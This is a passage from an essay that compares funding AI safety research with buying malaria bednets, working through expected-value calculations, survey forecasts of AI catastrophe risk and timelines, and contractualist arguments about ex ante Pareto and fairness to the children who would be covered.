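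On Jones's baseline, $1 million of safety work averts about one expected death in the whole world, while the same money spent on nets averts 200. The safety work therefore lowers each person's risk of death by about one in 8 billion, some 8,000 times less than the one in a million in the example. A person covered by a net would gain about four million times as much from the net as from the safety work, and a member of the pool would gain about 8,000 times as much from the chance of getting one. If every parameter takes the most favourable value in his main simulations, the safety work lowers each person's risk by about one in 300 million, which is still 300 times less than in the example.

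But Jones wasn't trying to estimate what the next million dollars would achieve. He chose the effectiveness figure without data and varied it from zero to 99 per cent. His curve is also nearly straight at the start, so the first million does only about 1.4 times as much as the average million in a programme costing a whole year's GDP. Returns to research usually fall faster than that. The first few billions might pay for the best people and the most promising ideas, in which case ε for a gift made today could be thousands of times higher than his baseline implies. The example's figure assumes that $10 billion would increase safety by a whole percentage point, which some people who work on AI risk would accept and many others would not.

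Researchers can compare child deaths in places with and without nets, but an AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can observe its rate falling as spending rises. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly how much spending was right (Gilson 2026). ε is far more uncertain than δ, and it would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe.

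### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Estimates of that probability come mostly from surveys. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 respondents. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

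AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

Some insiders are more worried. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable but says "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill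 Humans*. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began, but people who attend such events are not a representative sample.

Forecasters who were asked a narrower question are less alarmed. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than 10 per cent of humanity to die within a five-year period. The median answer was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

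These figures all differ somewhat from *c*, one person's risk of dying. The researchers' question includes futures in which people survive but no longer hold power, and the forecasters' question includes disasters that leave most people alive. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, a 10 per cent chance of takeover makes *c* about 5 per cent.

With ε fixed, these disagreements make little difference for a covered person. Raising *c* from 2 to 18 per cent lowers the net's value only from 490 to 410 times that of the safety grant.

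But a donor who thinks the risk is higher will often think that safety work reduces it by more. In Jones's formula, the reduction from a given sum is proportional to the size of the risk. If the safety grant removes a fixed share of the risk, one part in 100,000, then ε is one in a million when *c* is 10 per cent, as in the example, and half that when *c* is 5 per cent. The table shows how much the net, or the chance of one, is worth relative to the safety grant on each assumption.

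| Source of the estimate | *c* | Covered person, ε fixed | Covered person, ε proportional to *c* | Pool member, ε proportional to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, slow AI progress | 2% | 490 | 2,450 | 4.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023 median | 5% | 475 | 950 | 1.9 |
| AI researchers, 2024 median | 10% | 450 | 450 | 0.9 |
| AI researchers, 2024 mean | 18% | 410 | 228 | 0.5 |
| Harvard audience, mean | 50% | 250 | 50 | 0.1 |

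The net is worth more to the covered person in every row. For the average pool member, the safety grant becomes worth more than the net when *c* passes about 9 per cent, which falls between the researchers' two medians. Very little of this shift comes from survival dependence. As *c* rises from 5 to 18 per cent, (1 − *c*) falls by about a seventh while ε more than triples. A donor who moves from nets to safety work on hearing a higher probability of catastrophe is therefore relying mostly on the belief that the money will reduce that probability, and that belief has the weakest evidence in the comparison.

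## Whether the safety grant is better for everyone

If the safety grant were better for everybody, nobody would have a claim to the aid grant, and the overlap argument would settle the donor's choice. Philosophers and economists would say that the safety grant dominates the aid grant. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every person and better for at least one. The term also applies when an option is at least as good in every way the world might turn out and better in at least one.

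"Better for everyone" can mean several things. The safety grant has *ex ante Pareto dominance* if, when the donor chooses, nobody's prospects are worse with it than with the aid grant and somebody's are better. *State-by-state dominance* ignores probabilities. It holds for a person if she does at least as well with the safety grant as with the aid grant in every state of the world, meaning every way that things outside the donor's control might turn out. *Ex post dominance* holds in a single outcome if nobody ends up worse off than they would have been with the aid grant.

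An option improves a person's prospects if it is never worse for her and is better in some state that has a chance of occurring. The reverse is false, because a gamble can improve her prospects and still leave her worse off.

### Before and after the charity draws up its list

Suppose the charity has already decided where its next nets will go. In the example, the nets would not cover 7,999,600,000 of the world's 8 billion people. These people gain nothing from the aid grant, while the safety grant reduces their risk by one in a million, so their prospects are better with the safety grant. The 400,000 people the nets would cover have worse prospects with it, since a net is worth about 450 times as much to each of them as the safety grant. The safety grant therefore does not ex ante Pareto dominate the aid grant.

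The result changes if the charity has not yet decided who will get the nets. With *c* at 10 per cent, the safety grant is worth slightly more to an average pool member than her one-in-500 chance of a net. The overlap argument is strongest if everyone in the pool also runs the same risk from malaria, because the safety grant then gives better prospects to every person alive.

The claim that the safety grant is better for everyone depends on treating a three-year-old and a forty-year-old farmer as equally likely to die of malaria. On the earlier assumptions about age, a small child's chance of a net is worth five times the average. The safety grant would then be better for small children only if it lowered everyone's risk by more than 4.5 in a million. Nobody knows ε well enough to rule that out, so the grant could still be better for everyone in the pool, but on the example's figures it isn't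 once age is taken into account.

| When the donor asks | Who does worse with the safety grant | What each of them loses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the charity decides where nets go | Nobody, if everyone in the pool runs the same risk | Nothing |
| Once the charity has a list | 400,000 covered people | About 4.5 in 10,000 of their chance of surviving both threats |
| With hindsight | About 200 people whom nets would have saved | The rest of their lives |

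The table describes the same two grants throughout. Once the list exists, each of 400,000 people stands to lose a small chance of survival. In hindsight, about 200 of them bear the whole loss.

Fischer and his co-author at Rethink Priorities compared a gift for nets to drawing names at random. This treats the recipients as pool members, the only people in the example to whom the safety grant can look better. The comparison is a poor fit for a campaign like the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because nearly everyone that campaign aims to reach is a covered person from the start.

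### One child in six states

A net saves the life of a girl on the charity's list only if she would otherwise die of malaria. The safety grant helps her only if an AI catastrophe would otherwise happen and this grant would prevent it. The chances in the last column use the example's figures, with *c* at 10 per cent.

| Would she die of malaria without the net? | AI catastrophe | With the aid grant | With the safety grant | Better for her | Chance |
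|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Lives a full life | Dies of malaria | Aid grant | 4.5 in 10,000 |
| Yes | One the safety grant fails to stop | Lives until the catastrophe | Dies of malaria | Aid grant | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Yes | One the safety grant stops | Lives until the catastrophe | Dies of malaria | Aid grant | 5 in 10 billion |
| No | None | Lives a full life | Lives a full life | Neither | 90% |
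| No | One the safety grant fails to stop | Lives until the catastrophe | Lives until the catastrophe | Neither | 10% |
| No | One the safety grant stops | Lives until the catastrophe | Lives a full life | Safety grant | 1 in a million |

Neither grant dominates for her. The safety grant is better for her in only one state, where malaria would not have killed her. In the third row the safety work succeeds completely, but she still does better with the net, because without it she would have died of malaria before the success could help her. A net can therefore help even a child whom AI will kill later, since in the second and third rows it gives her every year up to the catastrophe.

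The net has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being the better option and the safety grant has a one in a million chance, a ratio of 500 to one. The earlier ratio of 450 to one was lower because that model didn't count years lived before a catastrophe. Neither ratio accounts for how much life is at stake in each row, which depends on when the catastrophe would happen.

The table assumes that malaria would strike before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would otherwise come first and the safety grant prevented it, a child who was going to die of malaria a year later would gain that year from the safety grant, and the net would have given her nothing. This matters only if the catastrophe would come within the few years that a net lasts. Some children would die of malaria even under a net, and neither grant helps them.

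The aid grant makes no difference, in any state, to a child who would not get a net. If malaria is going to kill her, it does so under both grants. Otherwise she does equally well under either, except in the one-in-a-million case in which the safety grant stops a catastrophe and saves her. The safety grant therefore dominates the aid grant state by state for her and for everyone else who would not get a net.

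### The people who end up worse off

The nets would save about 200 of the 400,000 people they cover. If each person's risk is independent of the others', the actual number would fall between roughly 170 and 230 about 95% of the time, and the chance that it would be zero is negligible. The safety grant therefore fails ex post dominance, because the donor can be practically certain that, if she funds safety work, someone the nets would have saved will die of malaria without having benefited from that work.

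The safety grant has a 999,999 in a million chance of making no difference to anyone's survival, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the grant did not stop it. In that case the aid grant leaves about 200 people better off and nobody worse off, so it dominates ex post. If the safety grant does prevent a catastrophe, it saves billions of people, but the 200 still lose whatever years the aid grant's nets would have given them before the catastrophe. Neither grant dominates then, though almost nobody would prefer the nets.

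What survives of the claim that safety work is better for everyone is a partial dominance. Counting only survival, and with a catastrophe that comes after the nets have done their work, it amounts to this:

- For the 7,999,600,000 people whom the nets would miss, the safety grant is never worse in any state, and it is better if it stops a catastrophe that would have killed them.
- For the roughly 399,800 covered people whose lives the nets would not save, the safety grant turns out no worse, but nobody can tell beforehand who these people are, and their prospects at the time of choice are better with nets.
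- For the roughly 200 people whom the nets would save, the safety grant is worse in every state.

Even this comparison slightly overstates the case for the safety grant. Nets also prevent illness that doesn't kill, so without them some of the 399,800 would lose months of health, and the parents of the 200 would lose their children.

Partial dominance of this kind is easy to achieve. Suppose the donor gave one dollar each to a million people in countries without malaria. Each of them would be better off in every state, and nobody outside the charity's list would be worse off. That is a weak argument for the handout, because almost any use of money is better for people whom the alternative would not have reached. The overlap argument was meant to show that even the person who goes without a net would come out ahead. She is the exception in the partial dominance, and pairwise comparison takes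 no account of how many others gain. A donor who adds up benefits has no use for partial dominance either, since she already has the totals.

### Better prospects for each, and a certain loss for some

That leaves one case in which the safety grant gives everyone better prospects, where all members of the pool run the same risk and nobody has yet decided who will get the nets. Philosophers disagree about whether better prospects for each member justify choosing the safety grant. Choosing the aid grant may seem perverse when it leaves everyone with worse prospects, but the donor also knows that about 200 members will die as a result of choosing the safety grant.

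The principle at issue is ex ante Pareto, which requires a chooser to take an option that gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative. A person's expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes for them, weighted by probability. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes how the US Preventive Services Task Force relied on this principle in 2009, when it decided against recommending routine mammograms for all women in their forties. The Task Force judged that the expected harms of screening modestly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although more women would die early of undiagnosed cancer without screening.

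Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gives the main contractualist defence of the principle. In his example, as Rüger (2018) describes it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about a thousand children will die if the chooser picks it. A chooser who looks only at the worst outcome for any child must therefore pick the first vaccine.

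Frick breaks the choice down into a million choices about one child each. If full health is worth 10 to a girl called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every other child, so the chooser can tell each child, whatever happens, that she did what was in that child's best interest. Rüger calls the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

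The same argument applies to the bednet pool. A guardian who cared about a single average member and put *c* at 10 per cent would prefer the safety grant to a one-in-500 chance of a net, and so would 200 million such guardians. If a child later died of malaria, the donor could tell the child's mother that, given everything anyone knew at the time, the safety grant was the better choice for that child.

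If the chooser gives the risky vaccine, however, about 999,000 children actually keep the use of both legs, whereas if the donor funds safety work, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone gains, and otherwise 200 people die for no benefit. A strict defender of ex ante Pareto would say this difference doesn't matter, because each person's prospects already include the odds. But a donor drawn to the principle by the vaccine case may find that her intuition depended on there being many actual winners.

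### Deciding as one would with full information

The main argument against ex ante Pareto comes from a case with two children. Adam and Bill will soon go blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves both children with considerably impaired sight, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve value at 0.8, where full sight is worth 1. The second fully preserves one child's sight and leaves the other's severely impaired, at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one who keeps full sight. The second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so under ex ante Pareto Teresa should choose it.

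But Teresa gives special weight to whoever ends up worst off. If she knew which child would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. She doesn't need to find out which, because her choice would be the same either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve turn this into the principle that if a rational chooser knows she would rightly prefer one option in every state of the world, she should prefer it now. Both children's guardians favour the gamble, but this doesn't count against the principle, because they favour it only out of ignorance, and Teresa knows that one of them is wrong about what is good for the child in his care.

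They apply this conclusion to well-off people deciding how to help strangers' children, and say that ex ante Pareto should play no part in cases closely analogous to Teresa's. The donor might therefore expect their argument to rule out the safety grant, since a fully informed guardian of each of the 200 would object to it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument doesn't apply to the safety grant, because the donor would fund the grant if she knew that it would stop a catastrophe and buy nets if she knew that it wouldn't. They say that their argument has no bearing on cases in which the chooser can't infer that she would prefer the same option in every state, or in which everyone's outcomes rise and fall together. Malaria deaths resemble the case of Adam and Bill, since some people lose while others don't, but in an AI catastrophe everyone would lose together.

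### The sealed list

The objection can be rebuilt with a stronger premise. Suppose the charity's list of villages is in a sealed envelope on the donor's desk. Until she opens it, under ex ante Pareto she should fund safety work, because that gives everyone in the pool better prospects. Once she opens it, she will know which 400,000 people each stand to lose about 450 times as much as anyone else stands to gain, and if she uses pairwise comparison she will buy nets. She can predict this before opening the envelope, because the same is true of every list that could be inside.

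A donor who follows both ex ante Pareto and pairwise comparison therefore has reason to leave the envelope shut, and even to pay a little to keep it shut. That looks irrational. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle doesn't rule it out, because it applies only when the chooser knows what she would decide with *full* information, and the envelope contains no information about AI. Ruling it out requires the stronger principle that a chooser should also decide as she would with *some* further information, whenever she knows what that decision would be. Many people would accept this.

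A donor who adds up expected deaths doesn't face the problem, because opening the envelope doesn't change her totals. A donor who follows Curran's ex post reasoning doesn't face it either. Even before opening the envelope, she counts the deaths of the 200 at nearly full weight and discounts everyone else's by 99.9999 per cent, so she buys nets whether or not she looks inside.

Rüger offers a case with the same structure. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurement. If the boxes are transparent and Zeta is visibly in the ordinary one, a contractualist must save her. If they are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. With a disfigured life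 worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the bystander lets the one person die and 9.52 if the bystander saves her. By ex ante Pareto, the bystander should therefore let her die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what the bystander ought to do.

He also objects that the number of hostages affects the result, although the harm to each individual stays the same. On his figures, ex ante Pareto would favour saving the person in the ordinary box if there were fewer than 21 hostages. The size of the bednet pool matters in the same way. If the pool were 400 million people instead of 200 million and the charity still had nets for 400,000, each member's chance of a net would halve, and the safety grant would look about twice as good to all of them by comparison, though the same 200 people would die. A view that was supposed to stop large numbers from outweighing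 one person's serious claim would then allow it whenever that claim was spread over enough people.

Defenders answer with the case of a single child who, with no one else involved, takes the risky vaccine because it is clearly the better bet for her, and dies. Frick argues that she has no complaint. An unlucky child among a million took exactly the same gamble, and the only thing that could give her a complaint is that, had she not died, somebody else almost certainly would have. But that is a fact about other children in other possible outcomes, and he says that counting it in her favour aggregates claims across possible worlds, which contractualists should not do. Rüger replies that combining chances in this way differs from adding up headaches, because somebody will actually suffer the death that the small risks add up to.

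### Frick's decomposition test

Ex ante Pareto faces a well-known objection. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful and deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects if the results cured enough diseases, but almost nobody thinks this would justify experimenting on an unwilling subject.

Frick applies a decomposition test to such rules. The test divides a policy into the voluntary actions that people will carry out at each stage, and the policy passes only if each action can be justified to every person when it is performed. The rule about experiments improves people's prospects when a legislature adopts it, but it fails the test because a doctor could not justify experimenting on the person whose number was drawn.

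Two cases by the philosopher Frances Kamm, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show the contrast the test is meant to explain. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer think it may forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian when the delay would kill the five patients in the back. The odds may be the same under both policies, but only the second requires someone to sacrifice a particular person on the spot.

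The test gives different results for similar gifts by the donor. If she pays for safety work before any list of villages exists, the gift passes, because it is a single action that she can justify to each pool member by their prospects, and it leaves her nothing to do to anyone later. If she promises $1 million a year to safety work for ten years, she performs ten actions, and by the third year the charity may have published where its next campaign will go. Her earlier promise doesn't excuse her from justifying the third payment to the people in those districts. If she ran the net charity herself and sold a warehouse of nets already assigned to named villages to fund AI research, she would be in the position of the ambulance driver who won't brake.

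But a donor could pass the test by arranging the timing, for instance by paying in December because the list comes out in January. The test was designed to stop people from using an earlier agreement as an excuse, and this donor would be using an earlier payment in the same way. To rule that out, a defender of ex ante Pareto must explain when a donor is entitled to rely on her ignorance.

### Ignorance that a phone call would cure

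Both sides of the dispute supply part of such an account. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if Teresa could learn which child the medicine would favour without giving anything up, she should do so, and that if she didn't, she could not justify the gamble to the child who lost by saying she hadn't known. Frick considers a vaccine that will fail certain children whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks giving it is permissible, because there are justifiable limits to what anyone must spend on finding out. The two positions agree when finding out takes little money or effort.

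The donor doesn't know which places will get nets, though she could probably find out by asking the charity. She also doesn't know which covered children malaria would kill, and nobody could tell her, because that depends on mosquitoes that haven't hatched. Only her ignorance about places makes the safety grant look better for everyone in the pool. The figure of 450 already accounts for her ignorance about the children, since it is an average over covered people whose individual fates nobody knows. So where a list of places exists or soon will, a donor who asks for it can no longer say that the safety grant is better for everyone in the pool.

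The argument in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) would lead to much the same result even if the charity refused to answer. Steuwer discusses cases devised by Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause a Floridian named Bob Johnson to lose his leg or release a dust cloud over 40 million Californians. In one version, the dust will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Steuwer holds that she has a complaint against certain death, even though nobody can identify her, because the facts that will cause her death are already in place. In another version, a roulette wheel picks the victim at random after the government has acted. No particular person faces certain death when the government chooses, so Steuwer thinks it may spare Johnson's leg.

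On this view, the strength of a family's claim depends on whether the allocation is settled. Families on an existing list have the full claims of covered people, even if the donor hasn't read it. Families whose chance of a net depends on something still undecided, such as where next year's floods occur, have only the weak claims of pool members.

The phrase "each person's prospects" is also ambiguous, because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. The prospects of "Amina, aged three" may be better with the safety grant, while those of "the first child on the charity's list" are far better with a net, and Amina may be that child. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that this leaves ex ante Pareto incompletely defined, and favours a reading on which one policy beats another only if it does so however we pick out the people. If descriptions such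 as "the first child on the list" count, the safety grant does not beat the aid grant even before the allocation, and the principle favours neither grant.

### Fair chances and the wishes of the pool

Fairness adds little to the case based on better prospects. Some philosophers hold that a person who loses out has less to complain of if she had a fair chance of winning. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether this is right, but show that it is compatible with their principle. Teresa can count "had an even chance of full sight" as part of Bill's outcome, and if that makes his bad luck sufficiently less unfair, she may choose the gamble after all. A child who dies of malaria after the donor funds safety work also had a chance of escaping a catastrophe, but it was one in a million. That would make her death only slightly less unfair, and she would have had a better chance of a benefit that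 reached her in time if the charity had drawn lots for its nets.

The other consideration is consent. Suppose the adults in the pool knew all the probabilities and voted for the safety grant. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respecting the voters' autonomy would require deferring to them, because they would lack full information and because autonomy requires deference only over choices people have a right to make, which doesn't include how to use a stranger's money. This reply seems weaker here than in their own case, where they know that better information would end the agreement and point to one medicine. Nobody can know how the pool would vote if its members could see the future of AI. In any case, most of those who would lose are small children, who would not have a vote.

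Even so, contractualists have generally moved towards judging actions by people's prospects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon has given up the ex post view he defended in 1998, and most contractualists now favour an ex ante view or a mixture of the two. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. A donor who doesn't buy nets has imposed no risk on anyone, so she owes less than a careless driver would. But the mother of a child who dies is in a similar position to those victims, because an ex ante view treats everything owed to her child as settled when the donor chose.

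## How the dates of aid benefits and of AI risk change the result

The comparison so far has counted only whether a person survives, so a catastrophe that would kill someone at sixty counts the same as one that would kill them at twelve. Counting years of life corrects this, widening the gap between the grants for covered persons and reversing the result for many members of the pool.

### Adding years of life

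Let *L* be the number of years a person would otherwise have left, and *D* the number of years until the possible catastrophe. A girl whom the net saves from malaria lives through the *D* years before the catastrophe in any case. She lives the remaining *L* − *D* years only if no catastrophe kills her, which has a probability of 1 − *c*. In years of expected life, the net is therefore worth

δ[*D* + (1 − *c*)(*L* − *D*)].

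The safety grant gives her nothing before year *D*. From then on it gives her *L* − *D* extra years with probability ε, provided that malaria has not already killed her, so it is worth

ε(1 − *m*)(*L* − *D*).

Suppose she would have 60 years left, the catastrophe would come in ten years and *c* is 10 per cent. If a net saves her, she can expect to live 55 of the 60 years. Her δ is 5 in 10,000, so the net gives her about ten days of expected life. The safety grant gives her a one-in-a-million chance of 50 more years, or 26 minutes of expected life. (The factor 1 − *m* would take off little more than a minute even for a newborn in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so the figures below exclude it.) The net is now worth 550 times as much to her as the safety grant, up from 450.

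Including dates changes the result more when the risk is high. When only survival counted, a net was worthless if catastrophe was certain. With dates included, a child saved by a net still gains ten years of life if catastrophe is certain to come in ten years, and the net is worth about 100 times as much to a covered person as the safety grant. The safety grant would be worth more to her only if the catastrophe were less than about six weeks away.

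Six weeks is too short, because it assumes that a net gives all its protection on the first night. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* (2025) pointed out that nets last about three years. If a net's protection is spread evenly over three years, the safety grant wins when a certain catastrophe is less than about ten months away. If the charity also needs a year to deliver the nets, the limit is about 22 months. The commenter concluded that AI should not affect a donor's willingness to buy nets unless the donor expects AI to matter within about four years. That is nearly right for a person covered by a net, but a child whose life was saved would still lose most of what she gained if a catastrophe came in year ten.

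The table shows how the date changes the comparison when *L* is 60 and *c* is 10 per cent. Its last column gives the value of *c* above which an average pool member, whose δ equals ε, would prefer the safety grant.

| Years until the catastrophe | Net, to a covered person | Safety grant, to anyone | Net worth how many times as much | Pool member prefers safety if *c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
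| 2 | 9.9 days | 31 minutes | 470 | 3% |
| 5 | 10.0 days | 29 minutes | 500 | 9% |
| 10 | 10.0 days | 26 minutes | 550 | 20% |
| 20 | 10.2 days | 21 minutes | 700 | 50% |
| 30 | 10.4 days | 16 minutes | 950 | Never |

The date of the catastrophe hardly changes the net's value to a covered person, but it greatly changes the pool member's threshold. When δ and ε are equal, she prefers the safety grant only if *c* is greater than *D*/(*L* − *D*). If the catastrophe is more than half her remaining life away, no probability is high enough for her to prefer the grant.

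This weakens the strongest case for the safety grant. If everyone in the pool ran the same risk from malaria and nobody had yet decided where the nets would go, the safety grant seemed to give everyone alive better prospects at a *c* of 10 per cent. When we count years of life, that is true only if the catastrophe is less than about five and a half years away. If it is ten years away, the chance of a net is worth 29 minutes to a pool member and the safety grant is worth 26. At that distance, if a donor thinks her money removes a fixed share of the risk, so that ε grows with *c*, she would find the safety grant worth more to the pool member once *c* passes about 11 per cent, compared with 9 per cent when we don't count years.

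Age also matters more now. For a small child in the pool, whose chance of a net is worth five times the average, the safety grant was previously better when *c* passed 80 per cent. With the catastrophe ten years away, the chance of a net is better for her at any *c* below 100 per cent. An adult with 30 years left still does better with the safety grant, by a factor of about 2.4, because malaria is so unlikely to kill him. But someone with fewer than about fourteen years left does better with the chance of a net, since he would probably die of something else before the date of the catastrophe or soon after it.

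### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows *D*, but both formulas are linear in *D*, so a donor can use the average of the dates she considers possible, provided they all fall within the person's lifetime. For example, a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over the next twenty years gives the same result as a 10 per cent risk in exactly ten years.

Some people think of catastrophe as a risk that recurs every year without end. If the risk is *h* per year, the chance that nothing has happened after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Adding up those chances over a life of *L* years gives the years a saved child can expect to live:

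(1 − e^(−*hL*))/*h*.

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, an aid benefit that would otherwise last 60 years lasts 56.5 years on average. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the average falls to 45 years. Over the full 60 years, the chance of catastrophe is 11 per cent at the lower yearly risk and 45 per cent at the higher one.

A constant yearly risk weakens the case for the safety grant. Suppose the grant lowers the yearly risk by the same tiny amount throughout a pool member's life, enough to cut her total risk by one in a million. Some of the catastrophes it prevents would have come when she was old, so at a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, averting her death gives her only about 31 more years on average. She would then get nearly twice as much from her chance of a net as from the safety grant. The safety grant would give her more only if the yearly risk passed about 1.4 per cent,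 which means a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe within 60 years.

However, most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in the years when companies first build systems capable of taking over, rather than constant from year to year. The dated formula works better for a risk like that, and the donor needs an estimate of when those years will be.

### Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive

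Forecasts made in 2026 of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In July, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of prediction, in 2047. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and its definition is demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that AI's recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

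If a catastrophe followed as soon as general AI arrived, these forecasts would put *D* at about two, six or 24 years. A covered person would gain between about 470 and 780 times as much from a net as from the safety grant, so the net is better for her under all three forecasts. For a pool member, the better choice depends on the forecast. She should prefer the safety grant if *c* is above 3 per cent when the catastrophe is two years away, 11 per cent when it is six years away, and 67 per cent when it is 24 years away.

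The date of arrival is only a proxy for the date of catastrophe, which might come years later or not at all. Predictions of this kind have also failed before. The Rethink Priorities essay cites Bertrand Russell, who expected that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, the twentieth century would see the end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of these happened. The essay argues only that a donor should keep some credence that ordinary aid will go on mattering, not that today's forecasters are wrong.

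### Cash, nets and deworming

Different kinds of aid deliver their benefits at different times, so a catastrophe would remove more of the benefit of some than of others. Suppose a poor family spends a cash transfer within two years. A bed net that averts a death does so within about three years, but the benefit is the decades of life that follow. Deworming pills cost very little and seem to raise children's earnings when they grow up. In GiveWell's model, the extra income starts eight years after treatment and lasts for forty years. The table shows how much of each benefit a catastrophe in ten years would remove, on average, at three values of *c*.

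| Kind of aid | When the benefit comes | Lost if *c* is 10% | Lost if *c* is 50% | Lost if *c* is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Years 0 to 2 | None | None | None |
| A death averted by a net | Years 0 to 60 | 8% | 42% | 83% |
| Deworming | Years 8 to 48 | 10% | 48% | 95% |

If *c* is 10 per cent, the choice among these kinds of aid hardly changes, because the losses are all small. But if a donor were certain of a catastrophe in ten years, a net would remain the better gift only if it were more than six times as good as cash in normal times.

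Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, worked out what such a donor should do. "Neartermists" here means people who give to global health or animal welfare. In the model, fast interventions, such as pain relief, help only while they last. Slow interventions, such as education that raises later earnings, go on producing benefits for years. The model assumes that these benefits stop when AGI arrives, because everyone is then either dead or very rich.

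The donor in the model has a fund that earns interest, and she decides every year how much to spend on slow interventions and how much on fast ones. Money spent on slow interventions adds to a stock that yields benefits each year and gradually wears out. Money spent on fast ones yields benefits that year only. Both have diminishing returns. The model gives less weight to benefits in years when AGI may already have arrived, and applies a further discount for other risks. It also includes a chance that the donor gets a year's warning of AGI, in which case she spends all her remaining money on fast interventions. The model finds the spending plan that does the most good.

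In Cook's first example, there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 75 per cent chance that it arrives by 2061. The best fast interventions do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money grows at 5 per cent a year, and there is an even chance of a year's warning. The best plan splits the money between fast and slow interventions. Some of the spending on fast interventions would make sense even without AGI, because the donor has already funded the best slow ones. If AGI is expected sooner, with a 50 per cent chance by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance by 2040, the best plan puts more of the money into fast interventions.

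Those ratios imply that a slow intervention does about twenty times as much good in total as it does in its first year. If its benefits fade at a steady rate, it takes nearly six years to catch up with a fast one. On these assumptions, a donor should give only to fast interventions if they are sure that AGI will arrive within five years, but not if they expect it in fifteen. Cook describes the model as sensitive to its inputs and built for illustration, so the six-year figure is only a rough guide.

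This model counts bednets as slow, although charities can hand them out quickly. It therefore implies that someone with short timelines should move from nets towards something like pain relief. But in the model, all slow benefits end when AGI arrives, whether people die or grow rich. That makes sense for extra income, which does less good to someone who is already rich, but a child saved by a net stays alive if AI goes well. The benefit of nets therefore depends on when a catastrophe might happen and how likely it is, rather than on when AGI arrives.

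Cook's recommendation is about which aid to fund and how quickly. The model doesn't include safety work, so the recommendation doesn't apply to whether the donor should fund it.

### How evaluators discount the future

Charity evaluators can already account for the chance that the future goes wrong through the discount rate, which makes a benefit count for less with each year of delay. At 4 per cent, a benefit next year counts for 1/1.04 of the same benefit today.

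GiveWell's discount rate is 4 per cent, which GiveWell (2020) explained in a short internal note as the sum of three parts. The first is 1.7 points for economic growth, because extra income does less good to people who will be richer. The second is 0.9 points for benefits that compound but that GiveWell doesn't measure, such as better nutrition. The third is 1.4 points for "temporal uncertainty", a researcher's judgment of the yearly chance that some event will stop the expected benefits from arriving. The note's examples are major changes in economic structure, catastrophe and political instability, so AI belongs here, though the note doesn't mention it. The third part excludes the recipient's risk of dying, which GiveWell accounts for elsewhere. The second researcher on the note thought the whole rate should be 6 per cent but accepted 4.

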